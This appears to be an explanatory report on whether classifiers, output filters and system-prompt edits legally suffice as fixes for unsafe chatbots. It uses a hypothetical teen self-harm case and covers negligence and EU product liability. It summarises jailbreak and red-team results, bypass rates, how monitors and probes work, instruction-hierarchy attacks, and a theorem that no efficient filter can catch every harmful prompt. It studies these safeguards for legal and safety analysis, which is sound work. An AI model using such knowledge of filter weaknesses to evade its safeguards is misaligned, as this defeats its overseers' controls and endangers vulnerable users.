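# Output filters, classifiers and system-prompt changes as legally adequate fixes for unsafe AI products

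## The parts of an AI product and the legal questions a fix must answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which generates text, and ordinary software around it. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. The surrounding software controls who may use the model, what text reaches it and what text comes back. A provider, the company that develops the product and puts it on the market, can therefore respond to a safety problem by changing the weights, usually through further training. It can also leave the weights unchanged and add or adjust an external safeguard, such as a filter, a standing instruction, a usage limit or a locked account.

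Providers often try an external safeguard first because it is quicker and cheaper. Whether that is legally enough depends on who is assessing it. A company that does enough to satisfy a regulator may still owe damages for an injury that happened before the fix.

### One request through a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a company called Studybell runs a homework chatbot on a model it trained itself. A fifteen-year-old girl who has been asking the chatbot about a history essay writes that she wants to hurt herself and asks for advice.

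Her message first goes through the account check, in which Studybell's servers look up whether her account is in good standing, what it may use and perhaps how old she is. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company can disable a ChatGPT account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and parents can link their account to a teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings. The account can also determine which later checks apply. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in May 2025 that it gives some users access to models whose output its filters do not restrict.

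Next, the software places the system prompt, a block of standing instructions in plain language, before the conversation. The model processes these instructions along with the girl's words. Engineers can rewrite the prompt at any time, and software can add to it during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of a user who seems to be trying to get spam or malware. Once a detector flags the attempt, the system adds further instructions to steer the reply.

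That detector is a classifier, a separate model (or a probe that reads the main model's internal signals) that scores text or images as allowed or forbidden. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with downloadable weights, returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and scores for each category of harm. The application around it uses the scores to let the message through, block it, ask the user to clarify, log it or send it to a person. The application also sets the threshold. Two companies running the same classifier can therefore treat the girl's message differently because people at each company made different decisions, which a court can examine.

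If the message passes, the model computes a reply from its weights. Engineers cannot simply delete a piece of bad advice from the weights, because it isn't stored in any one place, so the provider has to change the model through training. Anthropic's safeguards staff, for instance, work with the teams that fine-tune Claude (give it extra, narrower training) on changes to the reward models, which score the model's answers during training. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data, which affects what the model learns, and also runs classifiers and blocklists on live traffic, which does not. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained the image generator's "thinking" mode to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, and a separate monitor inspects the results.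 If the weights are run elsewhere, the trained behavior goes with them, but the monitor protects only the traffic routed through it.

An output classifier then scores the reply before the girl sees it. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, this is the last check, and it can block a forbidden reply even after an attacker has manipulated the agent. The design uses one language model to classify both inputs and outputs. For outputs, the model is given two written lists, one of what replies should look like and one of what they must never contain. In such a design, a fix can be as small as a new line in the second list.

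The last layer operates after the model has replied. Software logs the exchange, and automated systems pick out some conversations for people to read. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find misuse that shows only in aggregate. These reviews would not stop the first bad reply to the girl, though they might prevent the next one.

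The table shows who can change each layer and how quickly. The times are rough estimates and exclude the testing a careful company does before making a change live.

| Layer | Does a change alter the main model's weights? | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and access checks | No | Provider; a business building on the model; parents, for some settings | Seconds to lock one account, weeks for a new age check |
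| System prompt | No | Whoever runs the application | Minutes to hours |
| Input classifier | No (it has weights of its own) | Provider; a business can add another | Minutes for a threshold, days or weeks to retrain the classifier |
| Model weights | Yes | Provider, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Weeks to months |
| Output classifier | No (it has weights of its own) | Provider; a business can add another | As for the input classifier |
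| Logging and human review | No | Provider; a business can run its own | Hours for a new rule, weeks to train reviewers |

Studybell trained its own model, but many chatbots are offered by companies that rent a model from another company. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that such a company could confine users to a limited set of prompts or a known body of documents, switch on extra safety filters, or set up its own human review. It usually cannot retrain the model, which leaves external safeguards as its only fix short of changing supplier or withdrawing the chatbot.

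### Three questions about one filter

Suppose that on 3 March Studybell's chatbot gives the girl the advice she asked for, and she ends up in hospital. On 20 March the company leaves the model's weights unchanged but adds an output classifier that catches such replies and shows a crisis line number instead. Her parents sue for damages and a regulator opens an inquiry. Lawyers will argue about whether Studybell took reasonable care, whether the chatbot was defective when it harmed her, and whether the new filter is good enough. Each question has its own evidence and its own relevant date, although people often treat them as one question, "is a filter adequate?"

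A company is negligent if it owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and thereby caused an injury. The evidence here concerns Studybell's conduct up to 3 March: what it had tested, what earlier users had reported, and what a precaution would have cost. The speed of external safeguards can hurt the provider, because if Studybell had similar complaints on file in January and needed only two weeks to build the filter, it will struggle to explain why it waited for an injury. The parents will also find it hard to show that the injury would not have happened without the reply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from the University of Minnesota's law journals, predicts that negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. Mondaq's legal commentary *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate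 Product Liability Claims* agrees that causation is central, and adds that US courts have so far adopted no general theory of duty or defect for chatbots.

In Europe, each country's own law still governs negligence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss the gaps this left.

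Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. Many US states soften this for design defects by requiring the claimant to show that a feasible safer design existed, which brings back some of the reasonableness argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out the European version. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The test is objective, foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

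Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence where the defect lies in software, or in the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still controls the product. Studybell has this control because it runs the chatbot on its own servers and can update it at any time. However, under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better version or an update came later. The parents therefore need more than the filter of 20 March to prove a defect. They have to show that the chatbot of 3 March, without the filter, fell short of what the public could expect.

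Whether a fix is adequate is a question about the future, which courts can address with remedies other than damages. One is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which can apply to any layer of the product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks, until a hearing on a longer injunction. The order restricted one user's access without requiring any change to ChatGPT's weights.

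In a recall, the maker takes back, repairs or replaces products that people already have, or refunds the price, either on its own initiative or under pressure from an authority. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to send back, so the nearest equivalents are changing it on the server or switching the service off. Under the directive, a recall is one of the circumstances a court weighs when judging whether a product was defective, but it creates no presumption that it was.

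### Why it matters whether software is a "product"

Strict liability applies to products, so if a court regards a chatbot as a service, the parents must generally prove fault. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* discusses claims over AI services under professional liability. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the lawyer Rinkerman (2026) writes that product status in the United States exposes companies to strict liability claims over design, manufacture and missing warnings, to punitive damages if they knew of a danger and kept quiet, and to oversight by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which coordinates recalls.

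American courts have not settled whether software is a product. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts their traditional reluctance to treat it as one. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida allowed a strict liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed in the Garcia case, to the extent that it concerned the app's design. OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In filings in a set of consolidated cases, it calls ChatGPT a "software based service", a label that the National Law Review thinks would be decisive if a court accepted it. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company told another court that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

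K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that claimants increasingly aim their complaints at the deployed system, meaning its guardrails, default settings and routes for escalating a dangerous conversation, so that the case looks more like a dispute about design than one about speech. A safeguard outside the model's weights is still part of the product, so a missing or badly tuned filter can itself be the alleged defect.

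European law is clearer. The directive's definition of "product" includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the recitals name providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A component is any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it, which on a natural reading covers a classifier. Studybell would then be liable for a faulty filter it had bought from a specialist firm, and the firm could be liable too. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts in judging whether it is defective. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and a safety classifier sold on its own seems similar. It is still uncertain whether the directive covers the advice the girl read. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product", and Studybell might argue that the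 advice was information.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Every member state must bring its own law into line by that date, as Inside Privacy notes, but some will be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December Austria had not yet put a government bill before its parliament. Older chatbots stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was unclear, unless a later modification is substantial enough to make them new products in law. Under the new directive's own definition, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the hazard. Adding a filter will seldom meet that test, though replacing the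 model with a retrained one might.

### How the answers come apart

The regulator may find that Studybell's filter works well enough and close the inquiry. That decision applies to the chatbot from 20 March onwards. It does not affect the parents' claim, which concerns a reply that no filter checked. The parents might lose on negligence if Studybell had tested carefully and had no sign of the danger, but still win on strict liability if the chatbot was less safe than the public could expect.

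Conversely, if the evidence shows that the girl never read the reply, the claim for damages fails for lack of causation, but the regulator can still insist on a fix because the next child might read it. In practice, public and private cases proceed separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight complaints against OpenAI from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

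Suppose that in May a boy words his question so that the reply gets past the new classifier, and he is hurt as well. The classifier is part of the product that harmed him, so his lawyers will ask how often it fails. Studybell can point to a precaution it did not have in March. But it also knows much more than it did then about what its model can tell a child, and a court will judge its care in May in light of that knowledge.

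## Input and output classifiers: how they work and how often they fail

How often Studybell's classifier fails depends on what its engineers listed as forbidden, where in the exchange they put the check, at what score the software blocks a message, and who is writing the messages. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government laboratory, and nearly all of it concerns weapons and hacking. There is much less evidence on the kind of reply that hurt the girl.

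### From a written list to a score

Anthropic's researchers published the best-documented design in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and restricted content. Its chemical-weapons list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts acquiring or purifying certain chemicals. The permitted half is needed to keep the classifier from blocking every question on the subject.

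The engineers then use language models to generate many labelled examples. A model with no safety training writes questions and answers for each category on the list. Software translates and rewords these to create variations, and another model adds simulated attacks. The engineers mix in harmless queries and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection. The resulting classifier gives any text a score, in effect an estimated probability that the text is harmful. To cover a new danger, the engineers add it to the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without changing the main model.

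In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a longer list for the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it had released that June. The list sorts requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging, and many low-risk requests, though they still block a large share of the low-risk ones. The classifiers don't cover fraud or scams.

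Such a list is useful evidence because it records what the provider foresaw. If self-harm advice is on Studybell's list and a reply containing it gets through, the classifier made an error. If it isn't on the list, the classifier worked as intended and the complaint is about the design.

### Where the check happens

An input classifier can block a request before the model generates any text, but it can't assess the reply the model would have given.

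Users expect to see text appear as the model writes it, so Sharma and colleagues' output classifier scores the reply at every token (a word or fragment of a word) instead of waiting for the complete reply. Each score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the text so far. The software stops the reply the first time the score exceeds a threshold. It can't take back text already on the screen, so a reader may see the start of a harmful answer. The surrounding software can also fail. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which for a while looked like a complete defeat of the classifier.

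Some exchanges look harmless if one reads only the question or only the answer. To catch these, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Running a larger classifier over every reply takes a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more. The system can tolerate many false alarms in the first stage because a flag there leads only to a second check.

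In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes signals the main model already computes while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system gave the probe's score and the second classifier's score nearly equal weight.

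A classifier's correct score prevents harm only if it leads to some action. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege, among other things, that no action followed when OpenAI's systems flagged messages.

### What moving the threshold costs

Suppose Studybell's pupils send a million messages a day, including 1,000 requests for something the chatbot should not provide. The figures in this table are invented, but they show the pattern.

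| Block if the score exceeds | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless messages blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 200 | about 500 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | about 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 995 | 5 | about 50,000 | 5% |

At the middle setting, about five blocks in six are mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is half a percent, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 45 more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra catch. Whether that is too many depends on what happens to the pupils concerned. A mistaken block does little harm if it makes a crisis line number appear beside the normal answer, but more if it makes the chatbot refuse to discuss *Romeo and Juliet*.

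Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by first limiting false positives. They tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits. False positives could rise by at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from a public collection, and the limit was 5% on harmless prompts that look harmful. This is a sensible procedure for a company that wants customers to keep using its product. But a claimant's lawyer could use the record of it to show that the company decided how much inconvenience it would accept and then took whatever protection that allowed.

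With Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway, and says this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the launch version blocked almost every biology query and sent it to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the filter, though it later got a normal answer. Early figures from Anthropic, reported by Tech Jack Solutions, show that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, but that average doesn't show how often biologists were blocked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise warns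 that the company's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate with larger classifiers and more training data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reported a wide safety margin but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A provider that defends its threshold by saying a stricter one would block harmless requests may therefore have to explain why it didn't build a better classifier.

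### The first large test

Anthropic invited 405 testers, called red-teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its new classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field. The ten test questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

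Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Of the 113 reports the participants submitted, none contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. No participant got more than six answers with the full detail of an unguarded model, even when all of that person's reports were combined.

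To see how much each layer contributed, the researchers ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against different set-ups. They counted an attack as a success if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
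| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training removed two percentage points and the classifiers another 13.5, but the prompts were aimed at a system with classifiers, so they are a poor test of training on its own. The first row is oddly low for a model with no safety training. The researchers think the red-teamers had reworded their questions so much to get past the classifiers that many no longer drew out the forbidden information from any model. Training has also improved since then. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for the model before it, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. OpenAI also says the improvement holds over longer exchanges.

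The system behind the 0.5% figure also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractical. An improved version wrongly blocked about 1.74% of such traffic and did even better on the same sample of attacks, but no red-teamer had tried to break that version. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to just under 5%.

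The same method had a bypass rate of 0.5% in one test and nearly 5% in another because the tests used different attacks. Anthropic never tested a product that had both the lowest bypass rate and the lowest refusal rate, so an expert witness who quoted those two figures together would misdescribe the results.

### A cheaper system a year later

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamed four designs in a similar way, using eight questions about weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

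| Design | Running cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

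The clearest gain is that the final design needs about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier did, so a provider can no longer easily argue that good filtering is too expensive to run. To build such a classifier, a company like Studybell would still need the training data and the staff, or a supplier that has them. The refusal rate is also low, at one request in 2,000, including correct refusals and averaged over all users. Probes on their own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did, so chemists probably meet more refusals than the average suggests.

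The gain in robustness is harder to judge, partly because it rests on one discovery in 198,000 attempts. A standard 95% interval around that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rate for the oldest design. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme also found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the earlier two-stage design, but outside experts with automated tools later found universal jailbreaks for it. When a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreak, it therefore shows only that those participants, with those tools and incentives, did not find one.

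Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that evade the older classifiers and tried them on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy protects the public when the forbidden task is long and technical, because errors accumulate. It would do less to protect a child who got round Studybell's filter, because bad advice about self-harm can be dangerous even when it is inaccurate.

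### Tests by governments and by the companies in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' safeguards and reports the weaknesses to them. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covers models released up to October 2025. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

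In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, breaks this down by type of harm, giving about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The strong results therefore come from the few fields where companies have worked hardest, and Studybell could not rely on them to show that its own filter works. Davies also found that a model's general ability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists attack, so a provider cannot assume that a newer model will be safer.

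Later tests follow the same pattern. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

Fable 5 is a useful test of filters because Anthropic offers the same weights to selected partners, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the filters off, so any difference in behaviour between the two must come from outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes AISI's interim findings on Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but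 they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI warns against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods and was short of time.

Anthropic's own tests gave better results. In about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on another Claude model, members of the public found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a particular task. Participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a determined attacker might. An automated attacker that could do both completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. At launch, Anthropic said that governments, outside firms and its own staff had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing.

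The company expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and it has said that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Publishing such an estimate is good practice, but it makes it hard for a provider to claim later that a bypass was unforeseeable. The argument in court will therefore be about whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

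Within days, researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also produced more false positives in routine coding. The controls ended on 30 June. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

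The 99% figure covers one technique, so it is weak evidence about others, and it comes from the company that made the fix. The importance of the original bypass is also debatable. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker would have gained little. It has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, on which a technique that gives an attacker nothing new scores zero, however reliably it works. Otherwise the score rises with the number of tasks the technique unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. By September the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class for Fable 5.1. A scale like this can remind a court or regulator that residual risk, the expected harm left after a fix, depends on what gets through as well as how often.

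### What a low rate means after many tries

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to three rates from Anthropic's 2025 test, and to an imaginary filter ten times better than the best of them.

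| Chance of success per attempt | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (safety training only) | 78% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 2% (input classifier added) | 18% | 87% | almost certain |
| 0.5% (both classifiers) | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.05% (imaginary) | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A person could make that many in an afternoon, and a script could make them in minutes, unless the provider limits the number of requests or locks the account.

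Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how many attackers succeed. It can overestimate because some questions are much harder to get answered than others. In Anthropic's test, the easiest was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four. Suppose that 90% of attackers want something the filter never lets through, while the other 10% succeed on 5% of their tries. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 100 tries each, only about 10% of attackers will have succeeded, compared with the 39% the formula gives. The formula can also underestimate, because people learn from each refusal, share what works and adjust, which makes later tries more likely to succeed.

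The meaning of a published rate also depends on how many tries it covers. Anthropic's automated attacker could exchange up to 400 turns with Fable 5 on each task, so its 5% success rate covers many tries. Using 5% in the formula as the chance for a single message would greatly overstate the danger.

A filter that is sometimes bypassed can still make a harm unlikely if the harm requires many successful bypasses. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model of a weapons project as a chain of steps, with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, based on their most successful red-teamer. If a project needed detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, again assuming that the steps are independent and equally hard. The same filter may therefore protect well against weapons-making but poorly against self-harm, where one bad reply may be enough.

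These figures don't measure the failure rate among ordinary users. Red-teamers choose their words to defeat the filter, whereas most people never try. The girl in the Studybell example wrote what she felt. For messages like hers, the relevant figure is the miss rate on plain requests, which is usually lower than the bypass rate under attack, though it can be higher if the training examples didn't include the way teenagers write. Anthropic measured a miss rate of this kind when it ran Fable 5 on a hacking benchmark without trying to evade the filters. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions and missed 0.7%, but on average the flag came only after 27 turns, which would be late for a child in distress.

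Even at a low rate, misses also add up across a large user base. If Studybell's classifier misses 2% of the 1,000 dangerous messages it receives each day, about 20 get through without anyone attacking the system. Whether the main model then gives a harmful reply depends on its training. A negligence claim would depend more on the number of missed messages than on any red-team result, and Studybell can estimate that number by having people review a sample of the messages its filter let through.

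### A theoretical limit on filtering

Better engineering has lowered these rates, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that it can bring them to zero in every case. The paper considers a filter that screens a model's prompts without access to the model's internal workings. The filter must run much faster than the model, which is realistic because a provider whose filter was as capable as the model could use the filter instead. It must also let through nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a success.

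Their main theorem applies to any source *G* of varied, innocent prompts. For each such *G*, there exist a second source *G′*, about as fast as *G*, and a model *M′* such that prompts from *G′* can make *M′* produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than *M′* can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which can be created quickly but take a long computation to solve. Only the model has time to solve them. Cryptographers have a concrete candidate, but its security rests on an unproven assumption.

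The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model is like this. Ball and colleagues built *M′* for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that security flaws that once looked artificial have later cost money. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often a commercial chatbot's filter will fail. The theorem doesn't directly cover the probes in Anthropic's newer system, because they read the model's internal signals. Nor does it apply to retraining or unlearning, which change the model itself.

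A companion theorem shows that a model can produce harmful replies that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This matters where the harm is hard to recognise even in the full reply. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise. Much of what Studybell needs to catch is easy to recognise, since a school counsellor would spot most self-harm advice at a glance. The company could not use the theorem to excuse a filter that let such advice through.

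## System-prompt changes: fast, cheap and weakly binding

Without building a classifier, a Studybell engineer could have added a sentence to the system prompt on the evening of 3 March, telling the chatbot never to give advice on self-harm and to offer a crisis line instead. The model would then have received that instruction with every pupil's next message, at almost no cost. But no software blocks a reply that violates the system prompt, whereas a reply flagged by a classifier is stopped. The model usually follows the added instruction, but not always.

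### Where the priority comes from

A model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as one long text, with markers showing where each part came from. Models give the system prompt more weight only because they are trained to. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ranking that OpenAI uses. System messages, which come from the provider, rank first. Messages from the developer (the business that builds an application on the model) rank second, followed by the user's messages and then anything a tool returns, such as a web page.

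They define the ranking as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable replies. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the replies that the higher-ranked instructions still allow, and *C*ᵢ the replies that would satisfy the next instruction down. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If Studybell's prompt forbids writing pupils' essays for them, the model can still grant a pupil's request for help in French, but it should ignore a demand for a finished essay.

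Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to behave as if it were following this formula, though no code in the product computes it. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked rule, and a short program checked whether each reply kept the rule. Training then adjusted the weights to make replies that kept the rule more likely. A prompt edit therefore depends on the weights for its effect but does not change them.

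OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in its Model Spec. Some of the document's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that businesses and users can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models don't fully follow the document, partly because training can't cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 596 test prompts were everyday requests, many of them about tone or quality, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models follow safety rules.

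### How often the instruction holds

The broadest recent test of system prompts is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. It gave 32 model configurations a rule in the system prompt and then a user request that conflicted with it. On average, models followed the rule 84.6% of the time. Among the 12 configurations reported in most detail, the rate ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT-5.4. Models followed rules about permitted topics and opinions, the closest to what Studybell needs, 93.8% of the time, but they followed a rule against using any tools only 53.2% of the time. Even when the user's request was compatible with the rule, models failed to give a satisfactory response in 3.4% of cases.

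The wording of the rule made a large difference. A plainly stated rule held 78.3% of the time, and adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override it raised the figure to 93.2%. A company that wrote the plain version and never tested a firmer one may find it hard to call its edit a reasonable precaution, since the better version would have required just one more sentence.

With some models, the system prompt may even be the wrong place for a safety rule. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight open models on conflicts over matters such as language, format and content, placing the rule in either the system prompt or the user's message. The rule carried more weight in the system prompt for three models, but less for another three, including two of Meta's Llama models.

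These tests used fixed requests, but a determined user can keep trying. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to break rules such as a ban on revealing a PIN, with a bounty for success.

| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the tester succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same model, retrained to respect the ranking | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
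| Retrained model plus a second model checking its replies | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

They also put a written safety policy in the system prompt and tested both models on difficult conversations of the kind ChatGPT receives. The original model gave unsafe replies 6.6% of the time, and the retrained model 0.7%. At those rates, retraining would cut the number of unsafe replies to the 1,000 dangerous messages Studybell receives each day from 66 to 7. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly for Studybell, but the comparison shows why an expert can't judge a prompt edit from its text alone, since the same text can be a fairly good safeguard on one model and a poor one on another.

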